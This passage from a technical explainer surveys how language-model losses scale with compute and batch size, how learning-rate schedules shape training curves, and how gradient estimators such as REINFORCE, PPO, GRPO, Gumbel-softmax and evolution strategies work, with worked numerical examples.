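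The formula fits losses well within the range of the data but often predicts them poorly beyond it. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the formula described the losses well when fitted to all of Hoffmann's original runs, but when fitted only to the low-compute runs, it became less accurate on runs that used 50 times as much compute. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports that the formula's error stayed high for a model with 25.1 billion parameters, even as the fit included progressively larger models.

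*Skaling* (2026) attributes the extrapolation error of Chinchilla's formula to its structure, in which model size and data contribute separately to the loss. It proposes a formula that couples the two through one extra constant, which reduced the error in far extrapolation from 5.17% to 0.70% on one grid of runs. Chinchilla's formula was already accurate inside that grid. The design of the experiments also affects the predictions. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in another popular method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget to find the best model size.

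*ScAn-Bench* (2026) warns that the formula can fit a loss surface accurately without recovering the parameters that generated it. A value of α from such a fit is therefore weak evidence about the structure of text.

### The Noisy Quadratic System

Chinchilla's formula does not include batch size, so it predicts the same loss whether a million tokens are split into ten large batches or a thousand small ones. Li and Maddison's Noisy Quadratic System (NQS) accounts for batch size by simulating SGD, including its noise, on a quadratic.

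Let u_n be the distance from the minimum in direction n. For each of the first N directions, one step of the system is

u_n ← (1 − εQ/n^q) u_n + ε ξ_n

where ξ_n is random noise with mean zero and variance R/(B n^r), and B is the batch size. The remaining directions never move. Averaging over the noise after K steps gives the predicted loss, with factors of ½ absorbed into the constants:

L(N, B, K) = E + Σ_{n>N} P/n^p + Σ_{n≤N} (P/n^p) (1 − εQ/n^q)^(2K) + Σ_{n≤N} Σ_{k=1}^{K} (ε²QR / (B n^(q+r))) (1 − εQ/n^q)^(2(K−k))

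E is the irreducible error. The sum over n > N is the approximation error, which comes from having too few parameters. The next sum is the bias, the part of the initial error that training hasn't yet removed. Li and Maddison prove that for large K the bias shrinks at least as fast as K^(−(p−1)/q), which agrees with the loose argument above.

The double sum is the variance. Each step adds noise, which later steps gradually remove. In a long run with a small learning rate, these effects balance when direction n contributes about εR/(2B n^r) to the variance. Doubling the batch size halves this contribution, but with a fixed number of tokens it also halves the number of steps, which increases the bias. The best batch size therefore depends on whether the bias or the variance is larger.

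Small batches needed a further correction. Transformers contain layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the activations inside the network to a standard size. If the weights feeding into it all grow by a factor c, the output doesn't change, so the gradient shrinks by the same factor. The step is then c times smaller while the weights are c times larger, and the relative change is 1/c² of what it was. Growing weights therefore act like a falling learning rate. The NQS imitates this by periodically resetting its rate to

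ε_k = ε_0 × E‖w_0‖² / E‖w_k‖²

where w_k is the weight vector after k steps and E‖·‖² is its expected squared length. Without the correction, the system already predicted runs with large batches well, but it did badly on small ones.

The learning rate is redundant in the basic formula, since Q and R can absorb it. That leaves seven constants to fit. Li and Maddison first remove runs whose batches are so small that the LayerNorm effect matters. They then fit the seven constants by gradient descent on the squared difference between predicted and measured log-losses, starting from 1,000 random points. Afterwards, they use small-batch runs to guide the choice of an eighth constant, the initial squared weight length. The fit takes less than five minutes.

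### A test at a thousand times the compute

For the main test, Li and Maddison trained models of up to 2 billion parameters with the architecture of Pythia, a family of open language models. They fitted both formulas to runs of up to 6 × 10^16 operations and tested them on runs of up to 6 × 10^19, about 1,000 times as many. In a second test, they varied the batch size for models of 10 and 100 million parameters, using 4 to 16 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting. They also trained a smaller set of models on a different dataset with the architecture of Llama, another open family.

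The table gives the average Huber loss in units of 10^−5. This loss changes from quadratic to linear at an error of 0.001, so one unit corresponds to an average error of about 1% in the predicted loss.

| Runs | Largest gap in compute | Compared on | Chinchilla | NQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-like | 1,024 times | Fitted runs | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| | | New runs, varying model size | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| | | New runs, varying batch size | 9.8 | 5.6 |
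| Pythia-like | 64 times | Fitted runs | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| | | New runs, varying model size | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama-like | 6 times | Fitted runs | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| | | New runs, varying model size | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| | | New runs, varying batch size | 8.7 | 8.2 |

Chinchilla's formula fitted the small runs better than the NQS in every case but predicted the new runs worse. When the model size varied, the NQS's error hardly changed between fitted and new runs, which is good evidence that its extra constants didn't just overfit the data. The two methods performed similarly on the Pythia-like models up to about 20 times the fitted compute. Chinchilla's predictions worsened quickly from 100 times onward.

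On the 1,024-fold test, the NQS must have missed some runs by much more than its average error of about 2.5%, because its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, was about 4.7%. Chinchilla's root-mean-square error was about 9.5%. On the Llama-like models with varying batch size, the NQS was hardly better than Chinchilla by the Huber measure.

The comparison was reasonably fair. The NQS was fitted to extra runs with different batch sizes, but adding those runs to Chinchilla's data raised Chinchilla's error from 9.0 to 11.8. The models were unusual, though, with a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens and texts of 128 tokens. The largest compute budget is enough to train a 2-billion-parameter model on only about 5 billion tokens. It is unknown whether the NQS would stay as accurate over another factor of 1,000.

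The predictions are already useful for planning. Li and Maddison used them to choose model size, batch size and number of steps under two limits at once, such as compute and memory, and the choices were close to the best configurations they found by training. The system can't yet be used to choose a learning rate, because its predictions are more sensitive to the initial rate than real models are.

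The fitted constants are another reason not to take the quadratic literally. Li and Maddison fitted the system to Pythia-like models trained on the same dataset with two different optimisers. The irreducible error E was 1.12 for SGD with a constant learning rate and 0.45 for Adam with a falling one. If E measured how unpredictable the text is, changing the optimiser wouldn't change it. With the Adam constants, the formula also gives a loss of about 33 before the first step, whereas a network that gives all 3,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of log 3,000, or 8.0. So the system can predict the final loss even though it doesn't describe the loss surface at the start of training.

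### A convex bound that predicts learning-rate schedules

Simple models have also successfully predicted how learning-rate schedules affect training. Many developers now use a schedule called warmup-stable-decay, or WSD. After a short warmup, the learning rate stays constant for most of the run, then falls to zero in a final cooldown. The loss drops sharply as soon as the cooldown begins. Another common schedule lowers the rate throughout the run along half a cosine wave.

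Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared these loss curves with a bound for SGD on convex losses, essentially one that Aaron Defazio and colleagues proved in 2023. Let ε_t be the learning rate at step t, let G_t² bound the expected squared length of the gradient there, and let S_k = ε_k + … + ε_T be the sum of the learning rates from step k to the last step T. For any comparison point θ*, such as the nearest minimum,

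E[L(θ_T) − L(θ*)] ≤ ‖θ_1 − θ*‖² / (2S_1) + Σ_{t=1}^{T} ε_t² G_t² / (2S_1) + ½ Σ_{k=1}^{T−1} (ε_k / (S_k S_{k+1})) Σ_{t=k}^{T} ε_t² G_t²

The bound holds for the last parameters and doesn't need a smooth loss. The term with ‖θ_1 − θ*‖² falls as the steps add up to enough movement to cover the distance. The double sum is the price of keeping the last parameters instead of an average over the run. With a constant learning rate ε and a constant G, it equals

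½ εG² (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T−1))

which grows with the logarithm of T. The largest pieces come from the last few steps, so lowering the learning rate at the end removes most of the cost.

One example is a run of 10,000 steps in which G and the initial distance both equal 1 and the cooldown takes up the last 20%. At the best learning rate for this schedule, the bound falls from 0.043 at step 6,000 to 0.039 at step 8,000, and then to 0.022 by the end. A constant rate, tuned separately, gives a final bound of 0.033. A linear decay over the whole run gives 0.020, slightly better than the short cooldown.

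The drop depends on gradients that don't shrink to zero. When Schaipp and colleagues let G_t fall during the run, the drop was no longer clearly visible. In a real run, batch noise or kinks in the loss could keep the gradients large. Other researchers had explained the drop by the shape of the loss surface, for instance as a descent into a river valley. Schaipp and colleagues found the same drop in a convex problem with two parameters, so it doesn't require anything specific to neural networks and is poor evidence for a river valley, though one may still exist.

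They then used the bound to choose learning rates for Llama-type models with 124 and 210 million parameters. They had tuned the rate for 50,000 steps and wanted to continue to 100,000 or 200,000. The best constant rate falls roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so the tuned rate would be too high for the longer runs. Based on the bound, they multiplied it by 0.525 for the 100,000-step run and by 0.375 for the 200,000-step run, from step 40,000 onwards. This lowered the validation loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged. The unmodified runs would have needed about 6% and 7.25% more training to reach the same loss.

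The bound also predicts that a linear decay over the whole run needs about twice the learning rate of a schedule with a 20% cooldown. Runs of the 124-million-parameter model matched this prediction almost exactly. The linear decay reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with the 20% cooldown.

The theory is for SGD, but the Llama-type runs used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The theory also assumes a convex loss, and the loss of these networks isn't convex. Schaipp and colleagues say they can't explain why the convex theory matches the runs. An upper bound can have the same shape as a loss curve even when the loss isn't convex, just as the NQS can predict a final loss even when the loss surface isn't quadratic.

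The resemblance to real curves also depends on the choice of bound, and it disappeared when Schaipp and colleagues used a standard bound on the best loss reached so far. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) derives similar last-iterate rates, with 1/√T for the linear, cosine and WSD schedules and an extra logarithmic factor for a constant learning rate. But these rates compare runs of different lengths, each with its own schedule. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) points out that the loss within a single conventional run doesn't fall as 1/√t.

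*From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) reports that, in one case, the predictions of Schaipp and colleagues missed a reversal in the ranking of the WSD and cosine schedules. The paper's explanation is that when the weights grow, the same learning rate turns them through a smaller angle, so the effective rate can fall even while the nominal rate is constant. A bound based on these angles reproduces the reversal. The explanation is similar to the one behind the LayerNorm correction in the NQS.

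### From SGD towards Adam

The NQS and the convex bound both use SGD to predict networks trained with Adam or AdamW. *Scaling Laws of signSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) studies signSGD, which is closer to Adam and still simple enough to analyse. SignSGD moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Adam does the same if β_1 and β_2 are both zero and the tiny constant in its denominator is ignored, because g/√g² is the sign of the gradient g.

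In the regression problem with power-law features, SGD's steps get smaller as the errors shrink, but signSGD's don't. Near a loss of L, one signSGD step therefore makes about as much progress as 1/√L SGD steps, up to constants. If an error term falls as K^(−x) after K steps of SGD, it falls as K^(−2x/(2−x)) under signSGD. For example, an exponent of 0.5 becomes 0.67.

The fixed step size also has a drawback. The labels in this problem contain no noise, so SGD's gradient noise shrinks along with the error. SignSGD's steps don't shrink, so with a constant learning rate its noise never falls below a minimum proportional to the square of that rate. This minimum also rises with model size. SignSGD's best learning rate is therefore lower than SGD's.

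Kim and colleagues then ask how fast the loss can fall as compute grows, with the best model size and the best constant learning rate at each budget. For many combinations of feature and target decay, the loss falls as the same power of compute with SGD and signSGD. In most of the cases where noise limits SGD, the loss falls faster with signSGD. For example, if the feature variances fall as 1/n² and the target's coefficients as 1/n^1.25, the loss falls as compute^(−0.78) with signSGD and compute^(−0.75) with SGD.

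A cooldown helps signSGD because progress depends on the sum of the learning rates, while the remaining noise depends mostly on the last ones. Kim and colleagues prove that a WSD schedule improves the exponent when the features decay quickly and the target decays slowly. Their result gives a second reason for the cooldown, from a model with different assumptions.

Kim and colleagues only conjecture that Adam itself follows the signSGD law when β_2 is close to 1, based on a heuristic derivation and an experiment whose exponents matched well. Their theory also assumes a batch size of one, much smaller than the batches used to train language models.

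### Loss deceleration and the tokens behind the average

A plot of the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the number of steps should be a straight line if the loss follows a power law. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found two nearly straight lines with an abrupt bend between them. They call the bend loss deceleration. After it, the loss at step T is close to

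L_d (t_d/T)^(r_d)

where t_d and L_d are the step and the loss at the bend and r_d is the slope afterwards. This estimate was usually within 1% of the final loss.

In models of 14 to 472 million parameters and in two larger open OLMo models, the training loss fell quickly at first, then bent into a slower decline. Larger models generally reached a lower loss before the bend and slowed down less after it. The smallest model's loss curve bent at 4.05 and then had a slope of 0.013, so doubling the number of steps lowered the loss by only 0.9%. For the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, the bend came at 2.64 and the slope was 0.053, or 3.6% per doubling. Any simple model of the whole training run has to reproduce this bend, which a single power law can't do.

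Mircea and colleagues attribute the bend in the loss curve to conflict between tokens. They compared the loss on each token at step t and at step 2t. Around the bend, the average size of these changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which would slow progress by a factor of 1.5. Over the same period, the share of the changes that cancelled out rose from 50% to 95%, which slows progress by a factor of 10. After the bend, the network's predictions were still changing a lot, but improvements on some tokens were almost entirely offset by worse predictions on others.

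The gradients for different tokens also increasingly opposed each other, which accounts for most of the cancellation, at least for single steps. Overshooting doesn't seem to be the cause, because the loss surface along the update direction became flatter near the bend. The experiments show less clearly how conflicts build up over many steps. Calculating a separate gradient for every token would have taken too much compute, so the gradient measurements rely on a proxy.

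A quadratic model of the average loss can fail to show such conflicts between tokens. Suppose one token has the loss ½(w − 1)² and another has ½(w + 1)². Moving w from 3 to 2 lowers both losses, but moving it from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the second by 0.34 and raises the first by 0.16. The average loss is ½w² + ½ for every w, so a model fitted to it contains no information about how the two tokens differ.

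An accurate prediction of the average loss therefore leaves the network's outputs largely undetermined. If a network gives two target tokens, each in a different context, a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 0.693. Another network that gives the first target a probability of 1 and the second 0.25 has the same average loss, but sampling from it would produce the first target twice as often and the second half as often.

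## How to get a gradient from a reward that has none

The expected reward has a gradient even though the scorer and the sampler have no useful derivatives. Developers can estimate it from sampled outputs and their scores.

### The policy gradient

The expected reward for a prompt is the sum of π_θ(y | x) r(x, y) over all outputs. Changing the parameters changes how often the policy produces an output, but a given output still gets the same reward. The derivative therefore acts only on the probabilities:

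∇J(θ) = Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y | x)

Sampling can't estimate this sum directly, because its terms aren't weighted by probability. The derivative of a logarithm supplies the missing weight. Since ∇log π = ∇π/π, we can replace ∇π with π∇log π:

∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs. So a developer can sample one output, score it, and compute

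r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)

which equals the exact gradient on average. Statisticians call ∇log π the score function, so this is the score-function estimator. It never differentiates the reward. The scorer can be a unit test, a person or a lookup table, as long as it returns a number.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the resulting family of training rules REINFORCE and proved that, with a single learning rate, their average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward. He also showed that backpropagation can calculate ∇log π through any deterministic layers below the random choice. A language model has this structure, because everything up to the logits is deterministic. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

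∇log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Each term is the step that supervised training would take if y_t were the target token. The reward arrives once, at the end, and multiplies every term. Williams proved that the estimator is still correct on average, but reported that learning with it is especially slow, because it spreads credit and blame evenly over all the steps. If one bad line of reasoning ruins an answer, the good lines before it get the same blame.

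### Three outputs and a baseline

Suppose a policy has three outputs with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, each with its own logit, and only the second earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.2. If output y is sampled, the derivative of log p_y with respect to logit i is 1 − p_i when i = y and −p_i otherwise. The exact gradient of the expected reward with respect to logit i is p_i(r_i − 0.2), where r_i is the reward for output i, which is −0.14, 0.16 and −0.02 for the three logits.

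| Sampled output | Probability | Estimate using the reward | Estimate using the reward minus 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.06, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.7, 0.8, −0.1 | −0.56, 0.64, −0.08 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.14, 0.04, −0.18 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14, 0.16, −0.02 | −0.14, 0.16, −0.02 |

With the plain reward, four samples in five contribute nothing and the fifth is five times too large. The last column subtracts a baseline b from the reward. This doesn't affect the average, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

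Σ_y π_θ(y | x) b ∇log π_θ(y | x) = b ∇Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The argument holds only if b is independent of the sampled output. The baseline reduces the variance of the second component from 0.102 (0.2 × 0.8² − 0.16²) to 0.058 (0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.64² − 0.16²), so about 44% fewer samples give the same precision.

The benefit of a baseline can be much larger. If the scorer adds 10 to every reward, the exact gradient stays the same, but without a baseline the variance of the estimate's second component rises to 18.7. Each update then sharply raises the probability of whichever output was sampled, good or bad, and the best output gains only on average. Subtracting the mean reward removes this problem because it cancels the added 10.

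Williams notes that the mean reward isn't the baseline with the lowest variance. In the example, a baseline of 0.8 makes the second component exactly 0.16 for every sample, but it makes the third component much noisier. The variances of the three components add up to 0.182 without a baseline, 0.110 with the mean reward of 0.2, and a minimum of 0.069 with a baseline near 0.5. The best baseline is harder to estimate than the mean, though, and in the simulations Williams cites, learning was only slightly faster with it.

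The exact mean reward of a real policy is unknown. One way to estimate it is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several outputs for each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each output's baseline. If four outputs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓. Each baseline is independent of the output it applies to, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. Subtracting the average of all four rewards instead gives 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which are the RLOO advantages multiplied by ¾.

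### Supervised learning on the model's own samples

For a unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is a logistic function of the weighted inputs, Williams's rule without a baseline is

w ← w + ε r (y − p) x

where x is the input. This is the delta rule with the sampled output y in place of the target and the reward r in front. In a language model, the corresponding loss is the cross-entropy on text that the model has just written, multiplied by the advantage. The program treats the text and the advantage as constants and runs backpropagation as usual.

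If every output had the same weight, the average update would be zero, because a model's samples match its predicted probabilities on average. The training signal therefore comes entirely from differences between the weights. A negative weight makes an output less likely but doesn't indicate which output would be better.

The two kinds of training also differ in how the push changes over time. When the second output is a supervised target, the push on its logit is 1 − p_2, which starts at 0.8 and shrinks as the model learns. The average policy-gradient push is p_2(1 − p_2), which starts at 0.16. One exact policy-gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises p_2 to about 0.25. The supervised push would then be 0.75, but the average policy-gradient push rises to 0.19 because the policy produces the rewarded output more often. If p_2 were 0.001, the supervised push would be 0.999 and the average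 policy-gradient push would be 0.001.

So the data depend on the model. Each policy-gradient step changes the policy, so the outputs sampled for that step are no longer samples from the current policy, whereas a supervised dataset stays valid for the whole run.

### PPO

Generating long outputs is slow, so developers want to take several steps on each batch. From the second step on, the batch comes from an older policy, π_old. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio

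ρ = π_θ(token) / π_old(token)

where both probabilities depend on the preceding text. It also limits how far each token's probability can usefully move. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A )

where A is the token's advantage, c is often 0.2, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest limit. On the first step, ρ is 1 and the gradient of ρA is A∇log π, the plain policy gradient.

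Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the old policy sampled it, and its advantage is positive. The gradient pushes the probability up until it reaches 0.12, where the objective becomes flat and the token's gradient drops to zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient pushes the probability down only as far as 0.08. If updates for other tokens have moved the probability the wrong way, say to 0.07 when the advantage is positive, the token's full gradient still applies. But clipping doesn't reverse an overshoot, so if one step takes the probability from 0.11 to 0.15, the token's gradient becomes zero and doesn't pull the probability back.

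A fixed ratio limit allows only small increases in the probability of rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before it stops contributing to the gradient. Lambert warns that this can prevent a model from learning a key reasoning step to which it initially assigns a low probability. DAPO, a later method, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28.

PPO also trains a value network, usually another copy of the language model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. This allows the advantage to differ between tokens. Suppose a two-token output earns a reward of 1, and the network predicts 0.2 before the first token and 0.5 after it. The first token's advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it is measured against the final reward. If it is measured only by the change in the prediction, it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the second token gets the remaining 0.5.

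Generalized advantage estimation blends these two extremes with a setting λ. The first token's advantage is 0.3 + 0.5λ, or 0.775 at the common value of 0.95. A lower λ reduces the variance, because less of each advantage depends on the random text that follows, but it introduces bias if the value network's predictions are wrong.

### GRPO and groups with equal rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) dispenses with the value network. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives every token in output i the advantage

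A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group of outputs from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get that output's advantage. If two outputs out of eight are correct, and correct outputs get a reward of 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct outputs get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. GRPO then uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective.

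If all eight rewards are equal, every reward minus the mean is zero, so the group contributes no reward gradient, whether its outputs are all right or all wrong. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. If the loss includes a KL penalty, the group contributes only that penalty's gradient.

All eight outputs often get the same reward when a prompt is very easy or very hard. If each output is correct with probability q, this happens with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is under 1% at q = 0.5, 43% at q = 0.1 and 92% at q = 0.01. The exact gradient is nonzero in all these cases, but a group with identical rewards has no contrast from which to estimate it. Lambert recommends checking for this contrast first when a model isn't learning, and warns that a low sampling temperature can remove it by making the outputs nearly identical.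 RLOO has the same problem, but PPO doesn't, because its baseline comes from the value network. If that network predicts 0.2 and all eight outputs fail, they still get negative advantages.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. In a large group with pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so the division multiplies the plain policy gradient's update by 2 at q = 0.5 and by about 10 at q = 0.01. The update then follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √q instead of the gradient of q. This gives more weight to hard prompts with a rare success, which may be useful, but also to easy prompts with a rare failure. The division can also amplify meaningless differences. Two outputs with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get almost the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 1. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its advantages equal RLOO's up to a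 constant factor.

### Other departures from the plain gradient

Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each output, whereas the policy gradient sums it. A token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalized a tenth as much as one in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Tokens in short correct answers likewise get more reinforcement than tokens in long ones. DAPO divides the summed loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch, and Dr. GRPO divides it by a fixed maximum length, so that tokens count equally.

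Reusing samples causes further errors. The exact correction for an old output is the product of its token ratios, which can be very large. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. PPO and GRPO apply each token's ratio separately, which avoids such extremes but does not correct the output's probability exactly. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) takes the geometric mean of the ratios, 1.01 in this case, and applies it to the whole output. CISPO clips the ratio but treats it as a fixed weight, so every token keeps some gradient.

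With one gradient step per batch, all the ratios are 1 and clipping has no effect. Lambert notes that many developers run PPO and GRPO this way, so much of the theory about clipping doesn't apply to their runs. DAPO, by contrast, takes 16 steps per batch. Tülu 3 took four for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

Even a single step isn't exactly on-policy in large systems. Developers often generate text on separate machines while training continues, so the samples may come from slightly older parameters. With identical parameters, the generating and training software can still assign different probabilities to a token because they do the arithmetic differently. Many systems multiply the loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at a value such as 2 to limit variance.

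The mismatch also undermines the baseline argument. Suppose the training software computes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the samples come from 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. The average of ∇log π is then −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 instead of zero. If the average advantage isn't zero either, their product moves the policy in a direction unrelated to which outputs were good. A recent correction called score centering subtracts this average from ∇log π.

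### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimators

If the scorer is a differentiable network, developers can try to backpropagate through the sampling step. They first rewrite sampling so that the randomness comes from outside the model. Add noise g_i = −log(−log u_i) to each logit, where u_i is a random number between 0 and 1, and pick the token with the largest total. This gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Picking the largest total still has no useful derivative, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with

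ỹ_i = exp((z_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + g_j)/τ)

where τ is a temperature. The result is a blend of tokens that changes smoothly with the logits.

If the probabilities are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the random numbers are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the blend at a temperature of 2 is 0.51, 0.32 and 0.17. At a temperature of 0.5 it is 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01, and at 0.1 it is almost entirely the first token. The straight-through version sends the first token to the rest of the network and uses the blend only for the derivative. The scorer then receives ordinary text, but the gradient is still biased.

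Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, tested both estimators on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model continued film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. After 250 steps, the straight-through version scored 0.763 on new prompts, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE, 0.590 for plain Gumbel-softmax and 0.510 for PPO. The spread of its gradients was also much smaller than REINFORCE's, at 0.003 against 0.050. (The results table calls these figures variances and the text calls them standard deviations.)

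The comparison doesn't show that the straight-through gradient is better. The straight-through policy moved much further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE's stayed close to zero. All the methods used the same learning rate, and REINFORCE may have needed a higher one. The significance tests compare training steps, not repeated runs. Nel also reports no independent judgement of the text, so the higher score could partly reflect errors in the classifier.

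Plain Gumbel-softmax did badly. Nel argues that its gradients vary no more than REINFORCE's, but their measured spread was 68.44, which Nel attributes to exploding gradients. The planned cooling was also too slow for such a short run. The temperature fell only from 2.0 to about 1.82, so the blends stayed far from real tokens throughout.

These estimators also require the reward model to share the policy's vocabulary, so that a blend of the policy's tokens is a valid input. Nel therefore recommends PPO when the reward comes from an external program.

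### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies add random noise to the parameters instead of sampling different outputs. Let R(θ) be the reward that a model with parameters θ obtains, and let ξ be a list of independent draws from a standard bell curve, one for each parameter. The method maximises the average reward of the perturbed models,

F(θ) = E[R(θ + σξ)]

where σ sets the size of the noise. The perturbed parameters follow a bell curve centred on θ, and the derivative of its log-density with respect to θ is ξ/σ. The log-derivative identity then gives

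∇F(θ) = E[R(θ + σξ) ξ] / σ

Training can create perturbed copies of the model, score them, and move the parameters towards the copies that scored well. Averaging over the noise smooths out sudden jumps in the reward. For example, let the reward R be 1 when a parameter w is positive and 0 otherwise. At w = −1 the slope of R is zero. But if we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 1, about 16% of the perturbed copies get a reward of 1, and the average reward F has a slope of 0.24.

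In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to train every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each step used 30 perturbed copies of the model. The copies always chose their most probable token, so their outputs differed only because of the parameter noise. The program stored random seeds and regenerated the noise from them when needed. It also saved memory by not using backpropagation.

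Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose from 8% to 44% with evolution strategies, compared with 26% for PPO and 29% for GRPO with groups of 30. Evolution strategies beat the better of PPO and GRPO by 2 percentage points on a Llama model and by up to 28 on a Qwen model. All methods scored the same number of training examples. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout.

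The smallest Qwen model started at 0.1% accuracy. GRPO raised its accuracy to 0.5%, while evolution strategies raised it to 14.4%. Groups with equal rewards may partly explain the gap. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 97% of groups of 30 outputs contain no correct output. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the parameters directly can produce better models to continue from, even when the original model almost never succeeds.

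In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received rewards for short answers. GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. No such strings were observed with evolution strategies, even though they used no KL penalty. Evolution strategies also kept the policy closer to its starting point, with a KL divergence of 0.81 at a reward of 0.919, compared with 1.59 at a reward of 0.911 for the best GRPO setting. These results come from four runs per setting on one model, so they are weak evidence that evolution strategies resist bad rewards in general.

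It is surprising that 30 copies are enough. Earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more for models with at most a few million parameters, and the variance grows with the number of parameters. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate it for a reward that is locally linear in an m × n weight matrix. Scoring each perturbation with both signs, they find that N directions give a mean squared error of

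(mn + 1)/N × (squared length of the true gradient)

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 30 directions, the error is about 750 times as long as the gradient. But almost all of it is at right angles to the gradient, where movement doesn't change a linear reward. Along the gradient, the relative error is only √(2/30), or 26%, under the same assumptions. Evolution strategies can therefore make progress with very noisy steps, as long as the curvature in the other directions is small enough. Qiu and colleagues leave the question open but suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few directions.

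Perturbing every weight separately is also slow on modern hardware. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices. If each thin matrix has one column, the noise for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The update adds up many such perturbations, so it can still change the weight matrix in every direction.

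Kaya and Hashemi show that this shortcut raises the variance by only 0.098% at that size, but it introduces a bias, which is proportional to σ² for small σ and disappears when the reward is quadratic. In an artificial example with large noise, the bias makes the average update move away from a maximum. They also replace EGGROLL's paired evaluations with a leave-one-out baseline like RLOO's, so each perturbation needs one evaluation instead of two. In 14 language-model tests with equal training time, this gave 11 individually significant improvements and no significant losses. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 14.1 percentage points higher than with EGGROLL. The tests compare two kinds of evolution strategies and don't show whether either is better than GRPO.

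Evolution strategies need only a score for each perturbed model, so the score can depend on several of that model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses this to reward the relationship between a model's direct answer and a separate answer about its own knowledge. A policy gradient could also use this reward by treating the two answers as one longer output.

### Choosing an estimator

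When a unit test scores the outputs, the options are policy gradients and evolution strategies. A differentiable reward model also allows the Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimators. Direct preference optimization needs none of these methods because it trains on fixed pairs of outputs. In the table, bias means a systematic difference from the gradient of the expected reward.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Requirements |
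|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE or RLOO | None if the samples come from the current policy | High, but a baseline reduces it | Any scorer; several outputs per prompt for RLOO |
| PPO | From clipping, token-level ratios and value errors | Lower if the value network predicts well | Any scorer and a value network |
| GRPO | From clipping, token-level ratios and both normalisations | Falls with group size; groups with equal rewards give no signal | Any scorer and several outputs per prompt |
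| Gumbel-softmax | Falls as the temperature falls | Rises as the temperature falls | A differentiable scorer that accepts blends of tokens |
| Straight-through | Present even though the scorer reads real tokens | Low in Nel's test | A differentiable scorer with the policy's vocabulary |
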